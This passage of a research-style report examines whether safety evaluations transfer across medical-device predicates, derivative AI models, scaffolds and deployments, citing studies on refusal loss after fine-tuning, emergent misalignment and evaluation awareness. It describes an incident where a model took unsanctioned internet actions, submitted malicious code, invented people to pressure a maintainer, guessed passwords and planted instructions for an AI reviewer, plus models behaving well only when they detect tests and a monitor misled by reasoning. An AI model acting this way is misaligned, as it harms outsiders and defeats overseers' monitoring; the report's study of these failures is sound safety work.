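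When nearly every predicate has a clean record, learning that a particular one is clean changes the estimated risk for its successors very little, even if a recall would change it a lot. As an invented example, suppose 2% of predicates have had a Class I recall, and 0.3% of devices with clean predicates go on to have one. If devices with recalled predicates are 6.4 times as likely to be recalled, their risk is 1.9%, and the average risk across all devices is 0.33%. Learning that a device's predicate was recalled then raises the estimate almost sixfold, but learning that it was clean lowers the estimate only from 0.33% to 0.30%.

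The comparison also can't prove that the predicate caused the later problem, because the same manufacturer may have made both devices badly. An expert quoted by RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals, said that a recall can result from unforeseen events or a later change to the product. When the FDA clears a new device, it can't know whether the predicate will be recalled years later.

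A broader study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics* (2023), covered 510(k) devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. According to MedTech Dive, devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. The figure of 6.4 times is much higher, but it came from a study that counted only the most serious recalls and compared devices with matched controls rather than the average. Devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls, perhaps because flaws in those predicates had more time to appear.

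The main cause may be the regulations, which let manufacturers use devices with Class I recalls as predicates. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to choose whichever predicate makes clearance easiest. The recall data don't show what manufacturers or the FDA's reviewers believed about the risk.

### How chains of comparisons drift

Each 510(k) submission compares a device with an earlier one, which may itself have relied on a comparison, so small differences can add up. Suppose the original device is sound and nobody tests the later versions. As in the earlier worked example, each version has a 90% chance of inheriting a flaw from its predecessor and a 5% chance of gaining a new one. The risk of a flaw is then 5% in the first derivative, 9% in the second and 27% in the tenth, though each change may look minor to its reviewer. The FDA does review each device, so the risk should grow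 less in real chains.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the approvals of meshes that surgeons use to support weak tissue, and identified 11 that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before the modern rules took effect in 1976, and the FDA's website had no safety information about them. Six others had no public summary. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details, and presented no clinical data. The manufacturers may have given the FDA more than it published, but outsiders can't check what evidence supported the original approvals.

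AI medical devices also have such chains. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, the FDA cleared 155 of them through 510(k) in 2024. These devices relied on 141 different main predicates, 50 of which did not use AI. For instance, a program that finds tumors automatically might cite one that helps a doctor measure them by hand. The two could have the same purpose but fail in quite different ways. Of the 141 predicates, 137 had themselves been cleared through 510(k), so most of these chains were at least two comparisons long.

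Published evidence about such devices is often limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found reports with study details for only about half of them, and reports of a randomized trial for six. These gaps make drift harder to detect, but they don't show that the devices work badly.

Testing every device more thoroughly before sale might not catch every problem either. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research by Mooghali and colleagues on 193 high-risk devices that had gone through premarket approval. Most features of the devices and their pre-approval studies did not predict later recalls, so the researchers stressed the need to keep monitoring devices in use.

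### Approving changes in advance

Software changes more often than mesh does. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* found eight AI imaging products that manufacturers had improved and resubmitted to the FDA under the same name. Resubmitting takes time, which may discourage manufacturers from making useful improvements.

The FDA can now approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test them, and assesses the risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as the new version passes the agreed tests. For example, a company might plan to retrain its tumor detector on scans from more hospitals, and promise to release the new version only if it misses no more tumors than the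 old one.

Such a plan avoids repeated reviews without treating the old version's result as proof that the new one is safe. It also sets the pass mark before a launch deadline gives anyone a reason to lower it. If a similar plan for aircraft had allowed Boeing to adjust MCAS only within its original 0.6-degree limit, Boeing would have had to go back to the FAA to increase the limit to 2.5 degrees.

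The plan still depends on good tests. The Ariane 5 unit passed rigorous equipment tests, some harsher than the conditions its engineers expected in flight, but none used the new rocket's flight path.

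## Do derivative models keep the safety measured in the original?

Crashes and recalls reveal an inherited fault only after a product is in use. Researchers can look for one earlier in AI models by sending the same harmful requests to an original and its derivative and comparing their attack success rates, meaning how often each complies. Most derivatives tested this way have complied with more harmful requests than their originals, but some have complied with fewer. Most of these studies test refusals in small, downloadable models, so they provide less evidence about dangerous capabilities or about derivatives that large developers make and test themselves.

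### How refusals get lost

Training a model to refuse harmful requests usually comes late in its development. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, explain that this safety training uses fairly little data and often changes the model's weights only modestly. Its effects can therefore be shallow, and later changes to the model can undo them even if those changes are unrelated to safety.

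Each way of making a derivative could do this without any harmful training data:

- In fine-tuning, nothing stops refusals from weakening if none of the new examples calls for one.
- In distillation, the student may pick up the teacher's skills but not its refusals if few of the teacher's outputs are refusals.
- Compression rounds the weights or removes some of them, and the small errors could tip a borderline refusal into an answer.
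- In merging, one of the models may refuse less than the others.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether fine-tuning reduces safety because of the new content or because of the process itself. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on two collections of harmless questions and answers, then repeated the training with the same questions but with answers the model itself had written. Training on the model's own answers reduced safety much less, and with one collection the model at first became safer. New content or a new format therefore seems to cause most of the loss, so a derivative trained on unfamiliar material probably deserves more suspicion.

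### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In the best-known early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that drew a seriously harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The Llama 2 increase is more worrying for anyone relying on an earlier test, because many people would call 0.3% a clean result.

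Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave seriously harmful answers about 20% of the time. Requests about malware, fraud and political campaigning were among those where safety consistently fell most, so a single overall score could hide a serious problem in one area.

Those models are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, fine-tuned five models on each of four routine tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic or judging whether a film review was positive. The average attack success rate rose from 32.2% to 39.9%, but the models differed a great deal:

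| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, average of four tasks | After, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 35.0% to 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 36.2% to 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 45.9% to 60.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 34.1% to 44.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 20.2% to 27.4% |

Of the 20 derivatives, 17 became less safe and three became slightly safer. *SafeGene* describes the models as five families, but three belong to Alibaba's Qwen series, and those three account for about 90% of the average rise in attack success rate. The size of the change also depended on the training task, in a way that a team probably could not have predicted. Training Qwen3 1.7B to judge film reviews raised its attack success rate by 25 percentage points, while training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another raised it by only six.

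None of these original models came close to a clean result by this measure, though the measure depends heavily on which automated judge is used. When Wang and colleagues used a different one on samples of Qwen2.5 7B's answers, it counted 56 successful attacks out of 2,400 before fine-tuning and 80 out of 2,400 after. Those rates are about 2% and 3%, compared with 32% and 43% from the main judge. By either judge's count, attacks succeeded at least a third more often after fine-tuning.

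### Derivatives that other people published

Researchers who fine-tune models themselves may not do it the way ordinary developers would. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested ten derivatives that other people had already published. On 1,000 harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training, the average attack success rate was 44.5% for the originals and 53.8% for the derivatives.

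Nine of the ten derivatives were less safe than their originals, by 2.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The largest loss was in a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini trained to reason in Chinese. The tenth, a Russian-language version of Llama 3.2 1B called Vikhr, was 8.4 points safer.

The average rise of 9.3 points does not reliably predict the change in any one derivative. If the next derivative came from the same mix as these ten, and the changes followed a bell curve, a rough 95% range would be from 16 points safer to 35 points less safe. A team could reasonably expect some loss of safety but would have to test the derivative to find out how much.

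In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found a similar spread among 11 published derivatives of two small models. Eight scored lower on safety than their originals and three scored higher, with changes ranging from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 18. Vikhr was again among the safer derivatives, this time on different tests, which suggests that its improvement is real.

The derivative that gained 18 points was a version of Qwen3 1.7B trained to call other software. Its score for answering harmless requests fell by 30 points, so some of its extra safety may have come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

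A derivative's purpose did not show how safe it was. One trained on harmful data lost only 2.7 points, while one trained for coding lost 13.5. The sample isn't typical, though, because Han and Takahashi deliberately included some unsafe models. They also compared the internal activity linked to refusals in each derivative with that in its original. Some derivatives with nearly identical patterns had still become much worse on an overall score that combined safety, refusals of harmless requests and general ability. A team that calls two models similar because little has changed inside them could therefore be wrong.

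### The same training with a different random seed

Two derivatives can also differ by chance, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A number called a random seed determines these choices. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two datasets, repeating each run with five seeds and saving the model at five points. With the self-written answers included, this produced 150 versions, and they gave each one 440 unsafe requests.

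In the most extreme case, versions of Llama 3.2 1B trained on the same data with the same settings complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed. Some of that gap comes from randomness in the answers, since a single version also scored differently when the researchers retested it. But if a developer's limit fell between the two figures, whether the model passed would depend on chance.

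The direction of the change was much more consistent than its size. Each combination of model and dataset became substantially less safe with every seed, except when the model trained on its own answers. Testing one derivative therefore gives good evidence that a second one made the same way will also lose some safety, but poor evidence that the loss will stay within a particular limit. A team that retrains its browsing version every month on fresh data would need to test each new version.

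Safety after fine-tuning also depends on who does the fine-tuning. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same kind of harmless data through OpenAI's own service, the model became safer. They suspect that OpenAI had built protections into the service, whose log recorded a safety evaluation. They could not see what OpenAI had done, so the result doesn't show how well any such protections work in general, but it does show that fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe.

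Developers can often repair the loss too. Behrouzi and colleagues gave their ten derivatives a little extra safety training, which cut the average attack success rate from 53.8% to 0.8%. The training and test requests came from the same collection, so the result may overstate the improvement. A repaired model is itself a new derivative, so its developer can't rely on the unrepaired model's test results.

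### Distillation, compression and merging

A distilled model can pass the same test as its teacher and still be much easier to damage. Shang and colleagues compared five models of the same size that had become safe in different ways. One had learned from safety material throughout its initial training. The others had learned most of their general knowledge in the usual way, and three of these had also learned about safety from a teacher. The researchers then fine-tuned all five on school math problems:

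| How the model became safe | Attack success rate before math training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety material throughout initial training | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on safety material from the start, which corrected the student's own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Distilled from the same kind of teacher by copying its answers | 0.3% | 15.5% |
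| Distilled from a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% |

Before the math training, all five models looked safe. The third and fourth were almost indistinguishable, but after the training one was three times as easy to attack as the other. The test measured how often the models refused, but not how well their refusals would survive further training. In the earlier formula, models with the same clean result can have very different chances of gaining a new flaw.

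This suggests that developers could better test an original model that will have many derivatives by fine-tuning a copy on something harmless and measuring how much safety the copy loses. However, the model in the table whose safety was most durable averaged only 27% on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, while the others averaged 47% to 48%, so developers may not want to choose a model on durability alone.

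Distillation can also pass on bad behavior. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites work by Cloud and others in which a student model acquired its teacher's misalignment, a tendency to act against its developers' intentions.

There is less evidence about compression and merging. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and others suggesting that compressing a model heavily by rounding its weights to two bits each leaves it more vulnerable than rounding them to four or eight. A lightly compressed model may therefore resemble its original far more than a heavily compressed one.

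Merging can restore safety as well as weaken it. Wang and colleagues tried an existing repair method that merges selected parts of a fine-tuned model with a safer one. For fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the average across two of the tests from 47.5% to 37.8%, close to the original model's 35.4%. The effect of a merge presumably depends on which models are merged, so a team that merges its tested model with an untested one has a passing safety result for only one of them.

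### When narrow training has broad effects

The losses described so far all involve requests that a model should refuse. Fine-tuning can also change how a model tends to behave more generally, including in areas the training never touched. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment.

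According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to certain unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The researchers chose those questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Still, a team that retested only the model's coding would have missed the problem.

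In *Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 paper that introduced the finding, the broad misalignment did not appear when the training data gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as teaching security. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports similar misalignment after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because a company is more likely to overlook subtle errors in its data. But these experiments used whole datasets of wrong answers, and an ordinary dataset should contain far fewer.

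Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open models. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, to exclude ordinary losses from fine-tuning. They did this twice with different random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became broadly misaligned both times. Three others did so with only one of the seeds.

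*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, while *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Differences in data may explain part of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Chua and others in which Qwen3 32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. A team therefore can't rule out this risk by fine-tuning a model on one dataset and finding no misalignment.

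The effect also tends to appear late in training, after the model has learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training before it began and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Stopping early is a practical remedy, but a developer has to test the derivative repeatedly during training to know when to stop.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that common fixes can hide the bad behavior until a prompt resembles the original training, for example by including a code template. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the fixes also lowered the rate of misalignment on such prompts. But a derivative can pass a general test after such a fix and still misbehave in the job its developer trained it for.

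A good safety score for the original model may provide little assurance about its derivatives. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, although this may only mean that they were more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that an original model's internal activity while reading test questions could help predict how aligned its answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. Examining the original may therefore help identify risks in its derivatives that an ordinary pass or fail result doesn't show.

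### Siblings and successors

In Behrouzi and colleagues' results, derivatives differed from their originals about as much as siblings differed from each other, even though each sibling has its own training. The ten originals form five pairs of siblings, such as Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 14B. Attack success rates differed by an average of 11 percentage points between derivatives and their originals, 10 between siblings, and 22 between models from different pairs.

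With so few models, the gap between 10 and 11 isn't meaningful. But the comparison suggests that a result is more informative about a related model than an unrelated one, and that a derivative doesn't automatically deserve more trust than a sibling. The larger sibling wasn't consistently safer or more dangerous. It had the lower attack success rate in three pairs, though by only half a point in one, and the higher rate in the other two.

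Sibling models can also match on one safety test and differ greatly on another. Qwen3-VL 8B, which accepts text and images, comes in a standard version and a "thinking" version that reasons before it answers. When harmful requests arrived as text, attacks succeeded 44% of the time against the standard version and 43% against the thinking version. When the same kind of request arrived as an image, the rates were 84% and 22%. A team that tested both versions only on text could reasonably have concluded that they were equally safe and missed the large difference on images.

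Successors can also differ from earlier models. In Behrouzi and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 58% of the time against Qwen2.5 14B and 51% against Qwen3 14B, a next-generation model of about the same size. Wang and colleagues found a larger gap between two smaller models, 41% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 29% for Qwen3 1.7B. In both cases, using the older model's rate as an estimate would have overestimated the newer model's, but two comparisons can't show that newer models are usually safer.

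*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that safety changed even between training stages of a single open model, OLMo 3. A developer that tests a nearly finished model and then trains it a little more before release is in effect releasing a derivative of the model it tested.

### What users of open models learn

Someone who downloads a derivative may have no test results for it. Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 listed derivatives of just four small models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that safety evaluations do not transfer to derivatives, and that nothing ensures anyone will evaluate an open model's derivatives before people use them. The first claim is too strong if it means that the original's result is worthless, since related models tend to score more alike than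 unrelated ones. But the lack of any assurance that derivatives will be evaluated is a serious problem, because they vary widely enough to need checking.

The main source of information is usually the model card, a page that describes a model and its limits. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, 75.2% had a card with safety information, and only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable uses.

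Much of the safety information was too vague to help. Many cards included a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but no details of what was tested or how the model failed. More popular models did not have more thorough cards. The amount of safety information in a card depended mostly on who had made the model, and Qwen's cards tended to have relatively little. Qwen models made up about a fifth of the 500 and lost the most safety in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

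Model cards also often leave out which other models shaped a model, for example by generating its training data or acting as its teacher. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage" problem. If researchers warn of a flaw in a widely used teacher, people using its student models may never learn that the warning applies to their models. Safety information can also get separated from a model as people modify and reshare it.

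A longer card would not necessarily solve this. Han and Takahashi tested derivatives with and without safety notes on their cards, and both groups ranged from almost unchanged to sharply different from their originals. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list a model's ancestors and describe its safety training and its known failures under realistic misuse. For a derivative, the most useful addition would be the exact model version that each safety result came from.

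## Does a model's result hold in a new scaffold or deployment?

A model version's safety test result may not hold when that version runs in a different product. Giving a model tools, memory, new instructions or wider permissions can change what it can do and what it tends to do, even if its weights stay the same. In several comparisons from 2026, models handled harmful requests worse with tools than in plain chat, though some scaffolds made them safer.

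### What changes around the model

Tools add abilities, as shown by Project Naptime's large gains in finding software flaws. A model that can run the code it writes, for example, can find and fix its errors. Tools also let a model act as well as write. An agent with a payment tool can send money to a fraudster, while a chatbot without one can only agree to the payment.

A model can process only so much text at once, so on long tasks the scaffold periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. If the summary wrongly describes a stranger's computer as part of the exercise, the model may rely on that mistake for hours. On a long task, the model may also use up the permitted methods, after which it can continue only with forbidden ones.

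Instructions can make the same model more cautious or more compliant. Permissions largely determine how much damage a mistake does. The same wrong command might delete a test file in one deployment and a customer database in another.

### The same models in chat and with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched versions of 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. In one version the model could only chat. In another it had tools for actions such as wiring money or changing a student's grade. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by leaving out a required approval.

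| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama were almost equally safe in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over more than twice as often as Llama's. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. A scaffold that got it to use its tools more might make it much more dangerous.

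The instructions also affected the rates. A safety reminder cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's was still 39%, down from 63%. Instructions that encouraged tool use nearly doubled Mistral's rate but lowered Llama's from 37% to 25%. A team could hardly have predicted these effects from the chat results.

Some of the gap may come from wording, because the versions with tools named the tools to use. The measure also counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so it can detect losses of safety but not gains. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) gives a better idea of the net change, at least for models that accept images. Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools on every set of requests, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was the lowest without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

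An individual scaffold can reduce safety much more than the average scaffold does. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared scaffolds built for scientific work with the models inside them. One scaffold, DrugAgent, raised a model's attack success rate by 70 points and lowered its accuracy on a test of difficult science questions by 34 points, so a less capable agent isn't necessarily safer. Safety also fell in some scaffolds that improved accuracy.

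A scaffold can also improve safety. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks in a standard test when they ran as plain agents with tools. After the researchers added a step in which the model considered safety and a tool it could use to refuse, both models refused more than 90% of the tasks without further training. Judging the new agents by the plain agents' results would therefore have overstated their danger.

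### When a model and its filter miss the same requests

Developers often add a filter to catch harmful requests that a model would accept. Suppose in separate tests the model and the filter each miss 1% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.01%, or 100 requests in a million. If they miss the same requests, together they miss 1%, or 10,000 in a million, and the filter catches nothing that the model missed.

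The separate tests can't show which of these is closer to the truth. The missing figure is in this formula:

combined miss rate = model's miss rate × share of the model's misses that the filter also misses

If the filter misses 20% of the requests that got past the model, the combined miss rate is 0.2%, which is 20 times what it would be if the misses were independent. The team has to run the filter on the requests the model missed to measure that share. The misses probably overlap, because a clever disguise may fool both components and attackers look for requests that get past the whole system.

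Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 provides some evidence that how much a safeguard helps one model is a poor guide to how much it will help another. Testers hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read. Safeguards cut the share of successful attacks from 7.03% to 2.09% on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% on Mythos 5, a difference that could be chance. The few attacks that succeeded against Mythos 5 may also have been the ones its safeguards were worst at catching. When the agents operated a computer through its screen, however, the safeguards reduced successful attacks by a larger share on Mythos 5 (44%) than on Opus 4.8 (28%).

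One component can also cause another to fail. In a separate assessment of four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the most worrying case, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The monitor read the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated, and treated that description as correct.

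### Small error rates over long tasks

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of its actions and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one serious error is about 0.5% over five actions and about 63% over 1,000 actions (1 − 0.999^1,000).

To keep that chance below 5%, the error rate per action would have to be about 0.005% or less. By the rule of three, a team would need nearly 60,000 independent actions without an error to support a rate that low, far more than a few hundred error-free chat answers.

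Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer tasks go wrong than this calculation suggests. In Anthropic's coding tests without safeguards, attackers made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.45% of the attempts on Mythos 5 succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding, about 59% of the scenarios would have had at least one success. Only eight (20%) did. But within those eight, attacks succeeded about 2.25% of the time, five times the overall average. A deployment that resembled one of them would be much riskier than the average implies.

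### Grok's extremist posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic content. Four days later, xAI publicly apologized and blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot, which it called "independent of the underlying language model." The update was active for 16 hours, during which outdated code instructed Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone and context of the posts it was answering. When those posts were extremist, Grok tended to follow them instead of refusing.

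If this account is right, an accurate test of the same weights under the usual instructions could still have failed to predict what Grok did that day. But xAI was investigating itself, and its wording understates the model's role. The instructions contained no request to praise Hitler. A model with firmer refusals might not have done so, so the weights probably had a weakness that the new instructions exposed.

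### Mythos 5 attacks a real software project

The best-documented case of a model behaving much worse in a new setting happened during a safety test. Anthropic had published its system card for Mythos 5 about six weeks earlier, on June 9, 2026, and had rated the risk from misalignment as low. In behavioral tests, Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and better than all other earlier Claude models. It refused about 90% of malicious requests as a coding agent and 86% of harmful tasks when operating a computer.

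Anthropic had warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity suggested it was aware of crossing a line. On July 21 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

Between July 25 and 28, AISI had seven models attempt a hacking exercise on simulated networks, in 122 runs. It left internet access on and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off to find out the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

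In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer caught the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Mistakes in the setup contributed, because the instructions in some runs wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

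AISI itself had let its experience with older models make a newer one seem safer to test than it was. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models and, as it admitted, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because models with alignment training had not clearly needed such an instruction before. This is a single case, but it happened to professional evaluators, and the same kind of spillover could affect any team.

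### What the replays found

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the worst incident for AISI with a simulator in place of the internet. They paused the run just before the model submitted its malicious code, edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and then let the run continue.

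Mythos 5 attacked in every observed run, even after 16 such edits. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when the prompt also included a section telling it not to. Yet when it was asked directly, about four edits were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Someone who tested Mythos 5 only by asking it about the situation would have concluded that its judgment was sound, even though it went on to attack.

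The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an unrelated outside party that the model could attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to that party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8 and between 0% and 7% for the other five. Anthropic's tests had rated Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 as roughly comparable, but here their rates differed by a factor of more than seven. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its working text before it finished. The reasons it gave for stopping were also mostly practical obstacles rather than ethics.

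Anthropic examined the original records separately. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5 repeatedly guessing the evaluation computer's password in six of the eight other runs. In five, the model tried to plant instructions to sway an AI code reviewer. Anthropic considered the main case about as serious as the uploaded package.

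In its assessment of the package and three other incidents, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. The earlier results may still be correct for the situations they covered.

### When a model recognizes the test

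Newer Claude models attacked far less often in these replays. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being evaluated. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs, and later Claude models mentioned it much more often.

Suppose a model recognizes a test 90% of the time and always behaves well when it does. When it doesn't recognize the test, it misbehaves 20% of the time. Its failure rate would be 2% in tests but 20% in real use, if it never suspects there that it is being tested.

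A test without failures also provides less evidence if the model recognized that it was being tested. After 100 runs without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3%. If the model recognized the test in 90 of those runs, only the other ten show how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, and the upper limit rises to 26%.

Evaluators can't rely on discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model's awareness of being tested doesn't always appear in its written reasoning, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. Models may also recognize tests most often where doing so most undermines the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main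 behavioral tests. The share was highest in scenarios involving behavior such as resisting shutdown.

A model that thinks its surroundings are fake can also behave worse than it would in real use, because it believes nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such misconduct seriously. In the July incident, Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real people, often for poor reasons. For example, it argued that a file meant for AI coding assistants showed the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

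All this mainly affects evidence about propensities, though a model that recognizes a capability test may also fail it by holding back.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing the context in which people use it. In their example, the text of a phishing email may be ordinary, and the malicious part is often the web page it links to, which the model never processes. They conclude that defenses against misuse belong mostly outside the model.

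The Claude models partly support them. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Anthropic added cyber safeguards to it and offered it to the general public. Anthropic studied three of its own incidents in depth and found that those safeguards would have blocked all three. If so, the same weights would have caused serious trouble in one product and been stopped in the other.

But tests of the model can still show that some risks are limited. If a model fails at a dangerous task with good tools, skilled help and its refusals removed, the same weights are unlikely to manage the task in a plain chatbot. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in roughly this way on political influence campaigns. A version with reduced safety training met 67% of the success criteria in one scenario and 47% in another, and Anthropic judged that it would still need substantial human direction. That conclusion can reasonably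 extend to deployments with fewer tools, but not to those with a much better scaffold.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example is also about misuse, in which a person has the bad intention. But nobody asked Mythos 5 to deceive a software maintainer. A tendency like that is present in every deployment of the same weights, even if good safeguards keep it from causing harm.

A result from a riskier setup extends to a safer one only if the safer setup is the same model with protections added. In its system card, Anthropic reasons that Fable 5 inherits Mythos 5's resistance to hidden instructions, with its safeguards as an extra layer. But when those safeguards flag a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so the result for Opus 4.8 is the relevant one for those requests. In the coding tests with safeguards on, hidden instructions succeeded against Opus 4.8 about five times as often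 as against Mythos 5.

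## When do company rules and laws let one model's result stand for another's?

Company policies, and now laws in Europe and California, set conditions under which a developer can rely on an earlier model's result instead of testing a new version. Some of these rules require tests only when somebody has a reason for suspicion, while others require the developer to compare the new version with a model it has already assessed before relying on the earlier result.

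### OpenAI's exemption for derivatives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI may not release a model at the High threshold without adequate safeguards, and a model at the Critical threshold needs them even during development.

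The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. It gives four examples:

- a frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an agent that substantially extends what AI can do
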